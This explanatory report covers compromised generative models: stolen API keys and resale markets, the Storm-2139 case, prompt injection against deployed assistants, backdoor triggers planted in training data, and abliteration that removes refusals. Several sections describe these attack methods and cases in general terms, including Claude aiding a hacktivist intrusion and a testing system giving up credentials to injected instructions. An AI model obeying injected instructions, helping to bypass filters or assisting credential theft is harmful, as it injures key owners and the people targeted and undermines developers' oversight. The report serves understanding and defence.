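# Using compromised generative models to produce malware, spam, hate speech and advertising fraud at scale

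## What is a compromised generative model, and what is it used to produce?

A generative model is a trained system that produces text, computer code, images, audio or video in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models, as do image generators such as Midjourney. Some people use these models to write malware, spam, hate speech or filler for websites that defraud advertisers. Some of those people use a compromised model, meaning one that has lost its safeguards or whose output is controlled by someone the developer or rightful user never authorised.

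Developers build a model by training a large neural network on billions or trillions of examples, rather than programming its answers line by line. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Copying finished weights costs almost nothing, whereas developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

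The first stage of training gives a generative model broad knowledge, including knowledge of malicious code or racist abuse if the training examples covered them. In a later stage, the developer rewards answers that human raters approve of and penalises others, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This mostly leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a model that declines to write a computer virus may well be able to write one. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, that attackers can target this later training to restore capabilities the developer wanted to suppress.

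### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Users send it requests over the internet, through an app or from their own software. Requests from software include an API key, a secret string that gives access to the model and identifies the account to bill. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, while Claude is hosted only. Some developers also let paying customers retrain a hosted model on their own data without giving them the weights.

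Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that a developer uses to stop harmful output. A hosted model can have all of them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, versions of Claude that each check conversations for a particular kind of violation as they happen. Human reviewers work alongside them, and the company built in an option to switch off at least one tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

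Every defence on that list except the refusals depends on the developer seeing the traffic. A filter has to read a request to block it, and a ban has to apply to an account. The slower defences also depend on seeing the traffic, since according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company revises its usage policy and detection methods based on how people use the models in practice. Even on a hosted service, the developer sees only part of what is happening. When a business builds its own product on Claude, Anthropic sees the business's account but not necessarily the individual behind a request. In *API safeguards tools*, a page of advice for such businesses, Anthropic invites them to send scrambled user IDs so that it can pinpoint violations more precisely, but this is optional.

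Once somebody downloads a model's weights, the developer cannot see how they use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can ship filters with an open-weight model, but anyone running it can trivially disable them. Nor can the developer recall the copies, which the paper illustrates by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then returned to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that, after release, determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals, and the company could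 not add protections or revoke access.

The only safeguards left in a downloaded model are those that training built into its weights, namely its refusals and any gaps in its knowledge. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as suggesting that leaving a whole field of science out of the training data creates a safeguard that withstands tampering better than refusals do. The same approach has not worked for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, which is the relevant case for hate speech. Whether it can work for hacking, the relevant case for malware, remains an open question because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

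### Three kinds of compromise, and one thing that is not

Theft of access does not change the model, and its refusals and filters still operate. The attacker obtains somebody else's account or API key and sends requests at the owner's expense, or resells the access. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after "large language model", the usual name for a generative model that works with text. The requests arrive under the victim's name, which hides the thief's identity, and a ban would fall on the victim's account. Thieves could in principle steal the weights of a hosted model as well. That would be considerably worse, because they would then have a leading model with none of the safeguards that operate outside it, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025.

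An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered, or trained from the start, so that it does not refuse harmful requests. People alter models by further training or by abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the tendency to refuse without any retraining. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with less than $200 of computing, and another in which researchers stripped the protections from a hosted model through the developer's own retraining service. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not a complete defence, although the developer of a hosted model can shut down the altered version.

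Definitions of "uncensored" vary, and this affects the counts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models on the hosting site Hugging Face, using the term for any model that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. That definition includes some models whose makers never added refusals, as well as those that had them removed.

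Outsiders can also steer a model already deployed in someone's product, or tamper with it before it is deployed. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection.) This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a weakness that Vassilev and colleagues compare to a decades-old flaw in database software. For example, hidden instructions in a stranger's email might get an AI office assistant that reads and answers mail to send an advertisement to everyone in the address book. An attacker can tamper with a model earlier by planting examples in data that a developer will train on, or by publishing a doctored model for others to build on. A particular word or phrase later triggers the behaviour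 the attacker wanted. Researchers have found that such triggers can survive additional safety training. In all these cases, the person using the model is a victim and may not know that anything is wrong.

A customer who opens an account, pays for it and asks for something the rules forbid is not using a compromised model. That person has permission to use the model, the safeguards are in place, and the developer can see the requests and close the account. Jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, blur this distinction. A jailbreak defeats a safeguard for the length of a conversation but does not remove it, and the next user meets the same refusals. It therefore makes more sense to count a jailbreaking customer as a customer who breaks the rules. A thief with a stolen key may also jailbreak the model, and will probably have to if the model would normally refuse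 the request.

### Where existing classifications draw the line

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, sorted 191 cases from media coverage between January 2023 and March 2024 into those in which people exploited what a model can do and those in which they attacked the model itself, including by jailbreaking it. Nearly nine in ten cases were exploitation, and most of the attacks were research demonstrations. Only two attacks took place in the real world, and neither looks much like cybercrime. One was a tool that lets artists spoil their images for AI training, and the other was a chatbot that offered uncensored answers.

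Marchal and colleagues warned that real attacks might be going unreported, and their data end in March 2024, so the ratio is a poor guide to the present. The tactics they list do not include using a stolen account.

The January 2024 edition of NIST's catalogue had a category called "abuse", in which an attacker repurposes a system to achieve their own objectives, with hate speech and malicious code among the examples. The March 2025 edition replaced it with "misuse enablement", which Vassilev and colleagues define as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. The emphasis has moved from the attacker's goals to the circumvention of safeguards. Stripping out refusals fits the 2025 definition, and so does a jailbreak. Using a stolen key does not seem to fit by itself, since a thief can do so without touching any restriction on output. This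 gap is understandable, because the catalogue covers attacks that exploit how machine learning works, and stealing a key is ordinary theft.

### Malware, spam, hate speech and advertising fraud

Malware is software written to damage a computer, take control of it without permission or spy on its user. One well-known kind is ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

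Spam is unwanted messages that a sender distributes in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud. Business email compromise is a more targeted fraud, in which an email impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. (Despite the name, it need not involve a compromised model, or any model.)

Hate speech is expression that attacks or demeans people because of their race, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic. Legal definitions differ by country. German criminal law punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups, while the US Constitution protects much of the same speech unless it falls under an exception such as threats or incitement to imminent lawless action. Platforms and AI developers also have their own rules, so the amount of hate speech a study finds depends partly on which definition it uses.

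Advertising fraud makes advertisers pay for attention they did not get, typically by using software that poses as human visitors to view or click on advertisements. Many websites sell their advertising slots by automated auction. Each auction starts with a bid request, an automated message offering a slot for sale, and investigators often measure a fraud scheme by the number of bid requests it sends. A made-for-advertising site exists to show as many paid advertisements as possible, and it needs a great deal of content as filler. Running such a site is not necessarily fraud, but these sites suit fraudsters well.

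### Would an intact model have refused, and did the output reach anyone?

Two questions matter in any reported case: whether an intact model would have granted the request, and whether the output reached anyone. If an intact model would have granted the request, the compromise contributed little and stronger refusals would not have prevented the harm. Output that reached nobody has not yet caused harm, but it can be hard to find out whether it reached anyone. For malware, the best evidence is often telemetry, the data that security products send back from the machines they protect, because it shows what turned up on users' computers.

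Suppose somebody asks a hosted model for working ransomware. An intact model should refuse, and if it does not, a filter may still catch the request, though Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who set out to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate. A stolen key does not help with the refusal, because the thief gets the same model as everyone else. An uncensored model does help if it is capable enough to write code that works, so compromise could plausibly make the difference here. The finished code reaches no one until somebody gets it onto a victim's computer and past the security software there. If the only known copy is in a researcher's demonstration, it has reached no victim.

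Suppose someone asks for 600 words on how to brighten a small kitchen, planning to publish the article on a site where software will click on the advertisements. Any model will write it, because nothing in the request hints at fraud. A developer could not train a model to refuse the request without also making it refuse home-decorating bloggers. Monitoring might flag an account that orders ten thousand such articles, but a legitimate publisher might place the same order. Marchal and colleagues observed that producing content at scale often breaks no explicit rule of the tools involved. The fraudster doesn't need a compromised model, although a stolen key would make the articles cheaper.

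Reach is also measured differently for the kitchen article, by the number of advertisements shown and the money paid. The scheme makes money even if no person ever reads the article, because the victim is the advertiser, who pays for visits made by software.

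## How do attackers get the use of other people's models?

Anyone with a valid API key can use a hosted model, and the key's owner gets the bill. Attackers can therefore gain access by stealing a customer's credentials, without breaking into the developer's systems. In May 2024, researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an early case and named the practice LLMjacking. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reports that the attackers broke into a computer running an out-of-date web framework, stole cloud credentials from it and looked for language models they could use with them. Their software could test a credential against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

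In their tests, the attackers checked which models they could reach, how heavily they could use them and whether the account's owner kept a record of requests, without asking the models for anything of substance. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that passes requests between users and a model. A seller can use one to let many customers use a pool of stolen accounts without showing them the keys. Brucato took this as a sign that the thieves meant to sell access, though they might also have been after training data.

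Demand seems to have grown quickly. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, a follow-up from later in 2024, reports a tenfold increase in requests during July. Most of those requests had little to do with crime beyond the theft itself. According to the news site CyberInsider's summary of Sysdig's findings, most of the prompts were for role-playing conversations. Some users were in countries such as Russia, where big technology companies restrict access to their models, and one used stolen credentials to access Claude for an educational purpose. An intact model would answer many of these requests, so these users were probably trying to avoid payment or regional blocks more than refusals.

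The sample may well be skewed, though. According to Brucato, the proxy program's documentation states that the program will not use an Amazon key whose owner records requests. Researchers can read only recorded prompts, so they probably see the less careful thieves. Anyone producing something worse would have more reason to be careful.

### Why cheap access can produce an enormous bill

Brucato calculated from Amazon's prices that one stolen account could cost its owner $46,080 a day. Amazon's starting limit for Claude 2, one of the models the attackers tried to reach, was 500,000 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one). The average price for reading and writing text was $0.016 per thousand tokens, so running the model at that limit cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. The attackers could do this in several Amazon regions at once, and four regions would cost $46,080 a day. Brucato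 presented this figure as the worst case, and it does not come from a victim's bill.

Real bills of that size have since turned up. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who opened a bill in April 2026 and found $25,000 of usage he had not authorised, and an organisation that ran up nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. A related report from Okta, the login-security company where Kirk works, describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. The description of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands. Security companies tend to publicise the worst cases, and none of these figures measures what a typical victim loses.

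Google's researchers have found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off, according to 龙玥's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese-language report on an interview that Google's chief threat analyst gave the *Financial Times*. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which would fall to $6 at the full discount.

The price is far below the owner's bill because the seller pays nothing for the computing and the access might stop working tomorrow. Almost any price is profitable, and some sellers even promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account. The owner's bill depends on how much the thieves use, and many people can use one key through a proxy. Hard spending limits would cap the bill, but the software developer Simon Willison complains that AI companies still need to get better at offering them. Willison (2026), in *An Inside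 Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, wants applications that stop working the moment they reach a set sum. Okta reports that some AI providers log the user out and remove the payment card from the account when they detect abuse.

### Where the stolen access comes from

Many developers accidentally leave their keys in public code, phone apps or websites, and thieves search for them automatically. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, these exposed keys are the most common source for fraudulent resellers. One French-speaking thief, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the data-theft group ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys of every sort.

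Attackers also get access through malware that copies credentials from infected computers. It collects API keys and the session tokens that keep users logged in. A thief who copies a token can skip both the password and the second login step. Kirk analysed a file of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It held dozens of working API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. The token count probably overstates the supply of AI accounts, because a Google or Microsoft token opens many services and its owner may never have used a model.

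Some thieves pose as AI companies. Anthropic describes websites that offered several leading models at a discount and persuaded visitors to install software that stole their credentials. The software stayed on the machine, so when a victim noticed the theft and logged in again, the thieves got the new session too.

### The Storm-2139 case

One group that resold stolen access is known by Microsoft's name for it, Storm-2139. In July 2024, according to an account Microsoft gave in May 2025, its AI incident team found that somebody was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board known for hateful material. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia. Nearly everything public about the group comes from Microsoft, which is both the plaintiff and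 the seller of the service that the group abused, so most of what follows is allegation.

The service was Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to approved customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied them at various levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. Users needed no technical skill. They typed a description into the group's software, and a proxy attached a stolen key that they never had to see, sent the request to Azure and returned the picture.

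In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the ten defendants in its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025): Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft classes Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. It alleges that Yadegarnia controlled the image-making software and that the others each had a version of the proxy. Yuen's version used Google's cloud service, and Krysiak's and Tấn's versions reached several companies' models besides Microsoft's.

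Microsoft also alleges that two more people supplied the infrastructure, one apparently in Austria and one in Illinois. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again.

The complaint lists seven users, who are still unnamed. Four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly got into the service but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft was less careful in its May 2025 account, which put the number of users at ten and described all of them as producing forbidden images.

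Microsoft says the output was thousands of harmful images of celebrities, women and people of colour. Many were sexually explicit, and others were misogynistic, violent or hateful. Microsoft kept the images and the celebrities' names out of its court filings.

Stolen keys got the group into a restricted service at other people's expense, but they did not switch off its safeguards. Azure checks both the request and the result for hateful, sexual and violent content, and the group's requests were often refused. Users kept rewording them until something got through, then shared what had worked. Microsoft says it has since dealt with those methods. A paying customer could have tried the same wording, but would have risked losing an account in their own name.

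It is much harder to say how many people saw the images, because Microsoft has published no figure for views or copies. The number of customers is also uncertain. Someone claimed in an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was apparently trying to get a rival into trouble.

The lawsuit relies on laws against computer fraud and racketeering, and on copyright and trademark law. The trademark claim concerns a hidden label that Azure attaches to each image to identify Microsoft's service as the source. Investigators used the label to trace many of the pictures, although the group's system could remove it.

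The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the filings became public in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels began guessing one another's identities. Some posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, while others wrote to those lawyers to blame their associates. Microsoft says this quarrel helped it identify defendants.

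Little seems to have been reported about the case since then. In May 2025, Microsoft said it was referring other people, in the US and abroad, to law enforcement for criminal charges. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, includes a court-ordered seizure in the Storm-2139 case but no judgment or arrest. It also includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other operations, so Microsoft would probably have listed a comparable result here.

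### The market for discounted access

A thief can also use a model without stealing a key, because some organisations run models on their own servers and forget to put a password on them. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up decoy servers of this kind and recorded who connected. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They give an average of 972 a day, which implies about five weeks of traffic.

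Cohen and Fogel trace part of this traffic to a commercial operation. Automated scanners catalogue exposed servers. Typically two to eight hours later, other machines test which models each server offers and how well they respond. A marketplace sells the access for 40 to 60% less than the normal price. It claims to cover more than 30 AI providers, advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency. Cohen and Fogel attribute the marketplace, which was still operating when they published, to one person known only by aliases.

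The 35,000 sessions represent attempts to gain access. A scanner can produce hundreds of sessions without anybody buying or generating anything, and Cohen and Fogel published no sales figures. By late January, a separate campaign accounted for 60% of the attack traffic. It was probing the connections between models and company files or databases, apparently to get into the companies rather than to resell computing.

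A month later, Morin (2026) declared in *LLMjacking* that Sysdig's early prediction of a black market had been confirmed. Morin's main evidence is Pillar's investigation, so the two companies' reports should count as roughly one finding.

Many of the servers that companies run for themselves presumably use open-weight models. If a buyer's requests end up on one of these servers, the only safeguard may be the model's trained refusals, and even those may be missing.

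Resellers get much of the discounted access on sale in 2026 without breaking into anything. Willison summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into the relay market, where resellers pool access from many accounts and sell it through a proxy, well below the official price. The market seems to be mostly in China. Resellers get the access by abusing free trials, by passing requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots and sometimes by paying with stolen credit cards. The proxy software is legitimate, and ordinary businesses use it to spread requests across their own accounts. Lenhard relied mainly on a thread on a Chinese-language forum, which gives a good idea of how the trade works but not of how big it is.

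Buyers in this market want cheap tokens or a way around regional restrictions, and some collect a model's answers to train another model. A person in China who wants help with ordinary code has little reason to care about refusals. An intact model would usually have granted these buyers' requests.

Kirk found the same methods in use elsewhere. One service sold cheap access to Claude by hoarding the $100 credits that Amazon gives new customers. A mistake in its settings revealed nearly 900 active users. Another said it relied on credits for start-ups, which can reach $350,000 at Google. Okta also watched fraudsters target an AI video company's free trial and counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in one month from 251 internet addresses. Whether to call all of this LLMjacking is partly a matter of taste. A reseller that opens a thousand fake accounts does not steal a customer's key, but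 the developer or cloud company has not knowingly authorised the use, and somebody still has to pay for it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, reports that average marketplace prices for stolen accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had more than doubled during the year, and that demand had risen sharply. Mitchell (2026) summarizes the main findings in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

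A stolen account can double in price and still cost far less than a legitimate one, so the increase is compatible with the steep discounts. The average price may have risen because sellers now offer more expensive kinds of account, but the most natural explanation is that demand is growing faster than thieves can supply it. That would also explain why they have started looking in new places. Google reports that some credential-stealing malware now searches for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain keys in plain text.

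| Source | What the source sells | Discount or price change |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Fogel, January 2026 | Protection for AI systems | 40–60% off |
| Kirk, September 2026 | Login security | Sometimes 70–90% off |
| Google's researchers, as 龙玥 reports | AI models, cloud computing and security | Up to 97% off |
| Google's researchers, as Mitchell reports | AI models, cloud computing and security | Average price of stolen accounts more than doubled in 2026 |

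These discounts are hard to compare because they cover different mixtures of keys, subscriptions and pooled credits. They also come from advertisements, and buyers do not always get what is advertised.

### What criminals do with a stolen key

According to Anthropic, criminals can resell stolen AI credentials, use them for computing at the owner's expense, and hide behind them, because any records point to the rightful owner. Anthropic can observe how its own models are used across many customers' accounts, whereas Sysdig and Pillar saw only the requests that reached systems they were watching. But Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample of what people do with stolen keys.

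In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, using only stolen keys to access models. The hacktivist found keys that their owners had exposed in public, then rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic.

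Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The stolen material included party members' and donors' details, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined some of this with data from earlier breaches to build a dark-web service that let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. Claude helped develop the break-in method and write the software. Anthropic judges that a campaign on this scale would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

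The output plainly reached victims in this case, but the theft's contribution is less clear. The stolen keys saved money and made the activity harder to trace, but they left Claude's safeguards in place, so they do not explain why Claude helped with so much of the work. The hacktivist could probably have got similar help from a paid account, at least until Anthropic noticed and closed it.

Suspected members of ShinyHunters used stolen keys more opportunistically. When they found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched to using them for their own work. They used one such key for about three weeks, in effect at the victim's expense, while they broke into a French retail chain and continued work on a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic says the thieves took all of these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

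Buyers of stolen access can become victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

This deception makes reports about stolen access harder to interpret. A buyer who boasts that Claude wrote a piece of malware may have used a different model, perhaps one with weaker refusals. Sellers also present some well-known models as independent underground chatbots under new names. Only someone who can see the traffic, usually the developer, can say with much confidence which model produced what.

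### Taking over a deployed model by prompt injection

In the prompt injection cases that Anthropic and Google describe, the attackers were mostly after credentials, including the kind of keys sold in the market for stolen access. In Anthropic's clearest example, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The system handed over the credentials it held, including working keys for several providers' models. The criminal then used those keys to continue the attack on the company and to pursue others.

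In a follow-up campaign, the criminal tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed.

Google reports a related case, in which a group called TeamPCP spread malicious software through public code libraries that programmers build on. According to Mitchell, some of it left files on programmers' computers that got their AI coding assistants to run the attackers' scripts. The group was stealing credentials and private data that it could sell or use for extortion. In both cases an attacker got someone else's model to do what they wanted, but neither attacker used it to produce spam, hate speech or filler for advertising sites.

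An injected instruction controls one assistant, and only while that assistant is reading the planted material. Someone who wants ten thousand articles can get them far more easily with an API key or an ordinary subscription. Anthropic's report describes a French advertising agency that published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. The agency produced them by instructing Claude directly, through an account that Anthropic later removed.

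The relay market's use of customer-support chatbots is probably the closest thing to mass production from a hijacked deployment. A shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, and a reseller quietly sends it other people's requests. This could produce a great deal of text at the shop's expense. Willison's summary gives no figure for how much of the market works this way, and most of the buyers it describes wanted cheaper or less restricted access to a model, not a way to make it misbehave.

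## What is known about models whose refusals have been removed?

A stolen key doesn't remove a model's refusals, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can permanently remove its refusals. Hobbyists and companies have published thousands of these altered models. Finding out what people do with them is much harder because the models run on users' own machines.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

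Because refusals come from a late stage of training, more training can remove them. The new training data may be openly harmful, or it may just be conversations in which the model never declines anything. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that developers sometimes accidentally weaken a model's refusals while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Abliteration builds on this finding by editing the model's weights to disable that part, which makes the model much less likely to refuse.

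Removing a model's refusals used to take a specialist. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Free software can do the work automatically in a few minutes.

Hossain and colleagues, a group led from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested how well refusals hold up in 21 open-weight models. They applied nine kinds of modification to the models and searched for the most damaging version of each. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. At least one modification produced a score above 0.74 in every model, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

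Hossain and colleagues counted a modification only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition, some of the resulting models looked more harmful but may have been too damaged to be of practical help.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes these 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models, but each has at most 8 billion weights, and the most capable open-weight models are many times larger. The score measures how useful an answer looks, not whether the malware would run or the scam would fool anybody.

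### Counting uncensored models

The largest survey of uncensored models is the August 2025 study by Lin and colleagues. The researchers examined how models were related because they could not test them all. Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and each would have taken at least ten minutes to install.

The researchers first searched Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "lewd", and for the names of 41 well-known open-weight models. Together with two smaller lists, this gave them 17,104 models. They then mapped which models and training datasets derived from others, for example by retraining one model or merging two. Using the makers' own descriptions, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as having safeguards, then trained a neural network to extend these labels to other models on the map. If a model's parent is uncensored and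 its training data contain many harmful answers, the model is probably uncensored too, even if its maker doesn't say so.

The network labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models, about two thirds, as uncensored. The researchers had searched specifically for suspicious models, so this proportion does not show how common uncensored models are on Hugging Face as a whole.

The network agreed with the researchers' labels about 99% of the time. But those labels were based on what makers said about their models, so Lin and colleagues also put 55 harmful requests to 84 models that the network had labelled uncensored. They concluded that the label was right for all 84. They had picked only 48 of these at random, and the others were models from which the 48 derived. Even if the 48 were a simple random sample, finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or roughly 700 models.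 The researchers did find some errors during development. For instance, a warning about unpredictable output in the description of a small Llama model led the network to mislabel it, although the model has safety training.

Removing refusals made a large difference in the tests. Uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for 22 models that had safeguards. The figures were 89% and 30% for malware, 79% and 25% for fraud, and 53% and 19% for hate, insults and violence. Twelve abliterated models averaged 68%, compared with 13% for the models they were made from. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a model that gave a harmful answer with a disclaimer may have been counted as refusing.

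The models with safeguards still answered almost a third of the malware requests, so someone could sometimes have got malicious code from an unaltered open-weight model just by asking.

### Why the totals are too high

Nearly three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies made to run on smaller computers. One popular model can have many such copies. Lin and colleagues attributed only 548 models to abliteration, 1,620 to training on uncensored data, and 744 to merging models.

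A different problem is that the download figures may overstate demand for models that will help people break the law. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million. The study's broad definition counts it as uncensored, but it is a base model, which means it has only been through the first stage of training, and it never had refusals to remove. Its developer released it for others to build on, and people may download it for that purpose.

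Four more of the ten most-downloaded models are base models, from the older GPT-Neo and GPT-J families. Together the five account for about 50 million downloads, more than a quarter of the total. By contrast, 92% of the models had no more than 10,000 downloads each. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, since one person or automated system may download the same file many times.

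### What the models are for

Lin and colleagues worked out the models' purposes from the tags and descriptions their makers wrote. Many models appear in more than one row of this table.

| Declared purpose | Models | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
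| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2% |

The main demand seems to be for sexual fiction. Malware and hate speech are a small part of what the makers of these models advertise, but a model advertised for one purpose will often work for another, and "general uncensored content" could include anything.

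The researchers identified 52 websites that used uncensored models, of which 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Two of the seven directories they searched list only adult chatbots, so the sample is skewed towards sexual services. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, at least 183 of whom said they had paid for it. Some of this role-play may be criminal, since some prompts on Muah.AI reportedly involved child sexual abuse.

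Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used uncensored models. Most were innocent, such as tools for processing documents or running a voice assistant on the user's own computer. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling. One of the 14, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler's speeches and answered nearly every hateful prompt it received in tests. The researchers do not report how many people use it.

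They also went through 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 about uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to the chatbots that criminals sell. However, the researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed any seller who renamed a model, as Muah.AI had done with its own models.

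### How the numbers have changed since 2025

In May 2026, Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, found that abliterated models now outnumber models stripped of their safeguards by other methods. Lin and colleagues had found the reverse a year earlier, but they counted compressed copies separately, and the newer count probably includes those copies.

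Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Lin and colleagues' total for July 2025 is far higher, but it also includes models that were not labelled this way, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

One free abliteration program seems to account for much of the growth. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, reports that people have used it to make more than 3,500 model variants, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to a summary by the law firm Akerman. Weidmann describes AI models as tools like search engines, and objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Schwartz and others who worry about these models accept that they have legitimate uses, such as security research or helping police simulate a terrorist attack.

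The models that people remove refusals from have also become much more capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in September. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in separate tests a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

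A cheap laptop can run a small abliterated model, but a model as large as GLM-5.3 needs expensive servers. People who cannot afford the servers can rent an altered model instead. Gizmodo reports that a Californian start-up called Abliteration sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 and promises AI that "doesn't say no". People also publish altered versions on Hugging Face. In early October the site took down one that its maker had labelled for offensive hacking, but similar models were still there in November.

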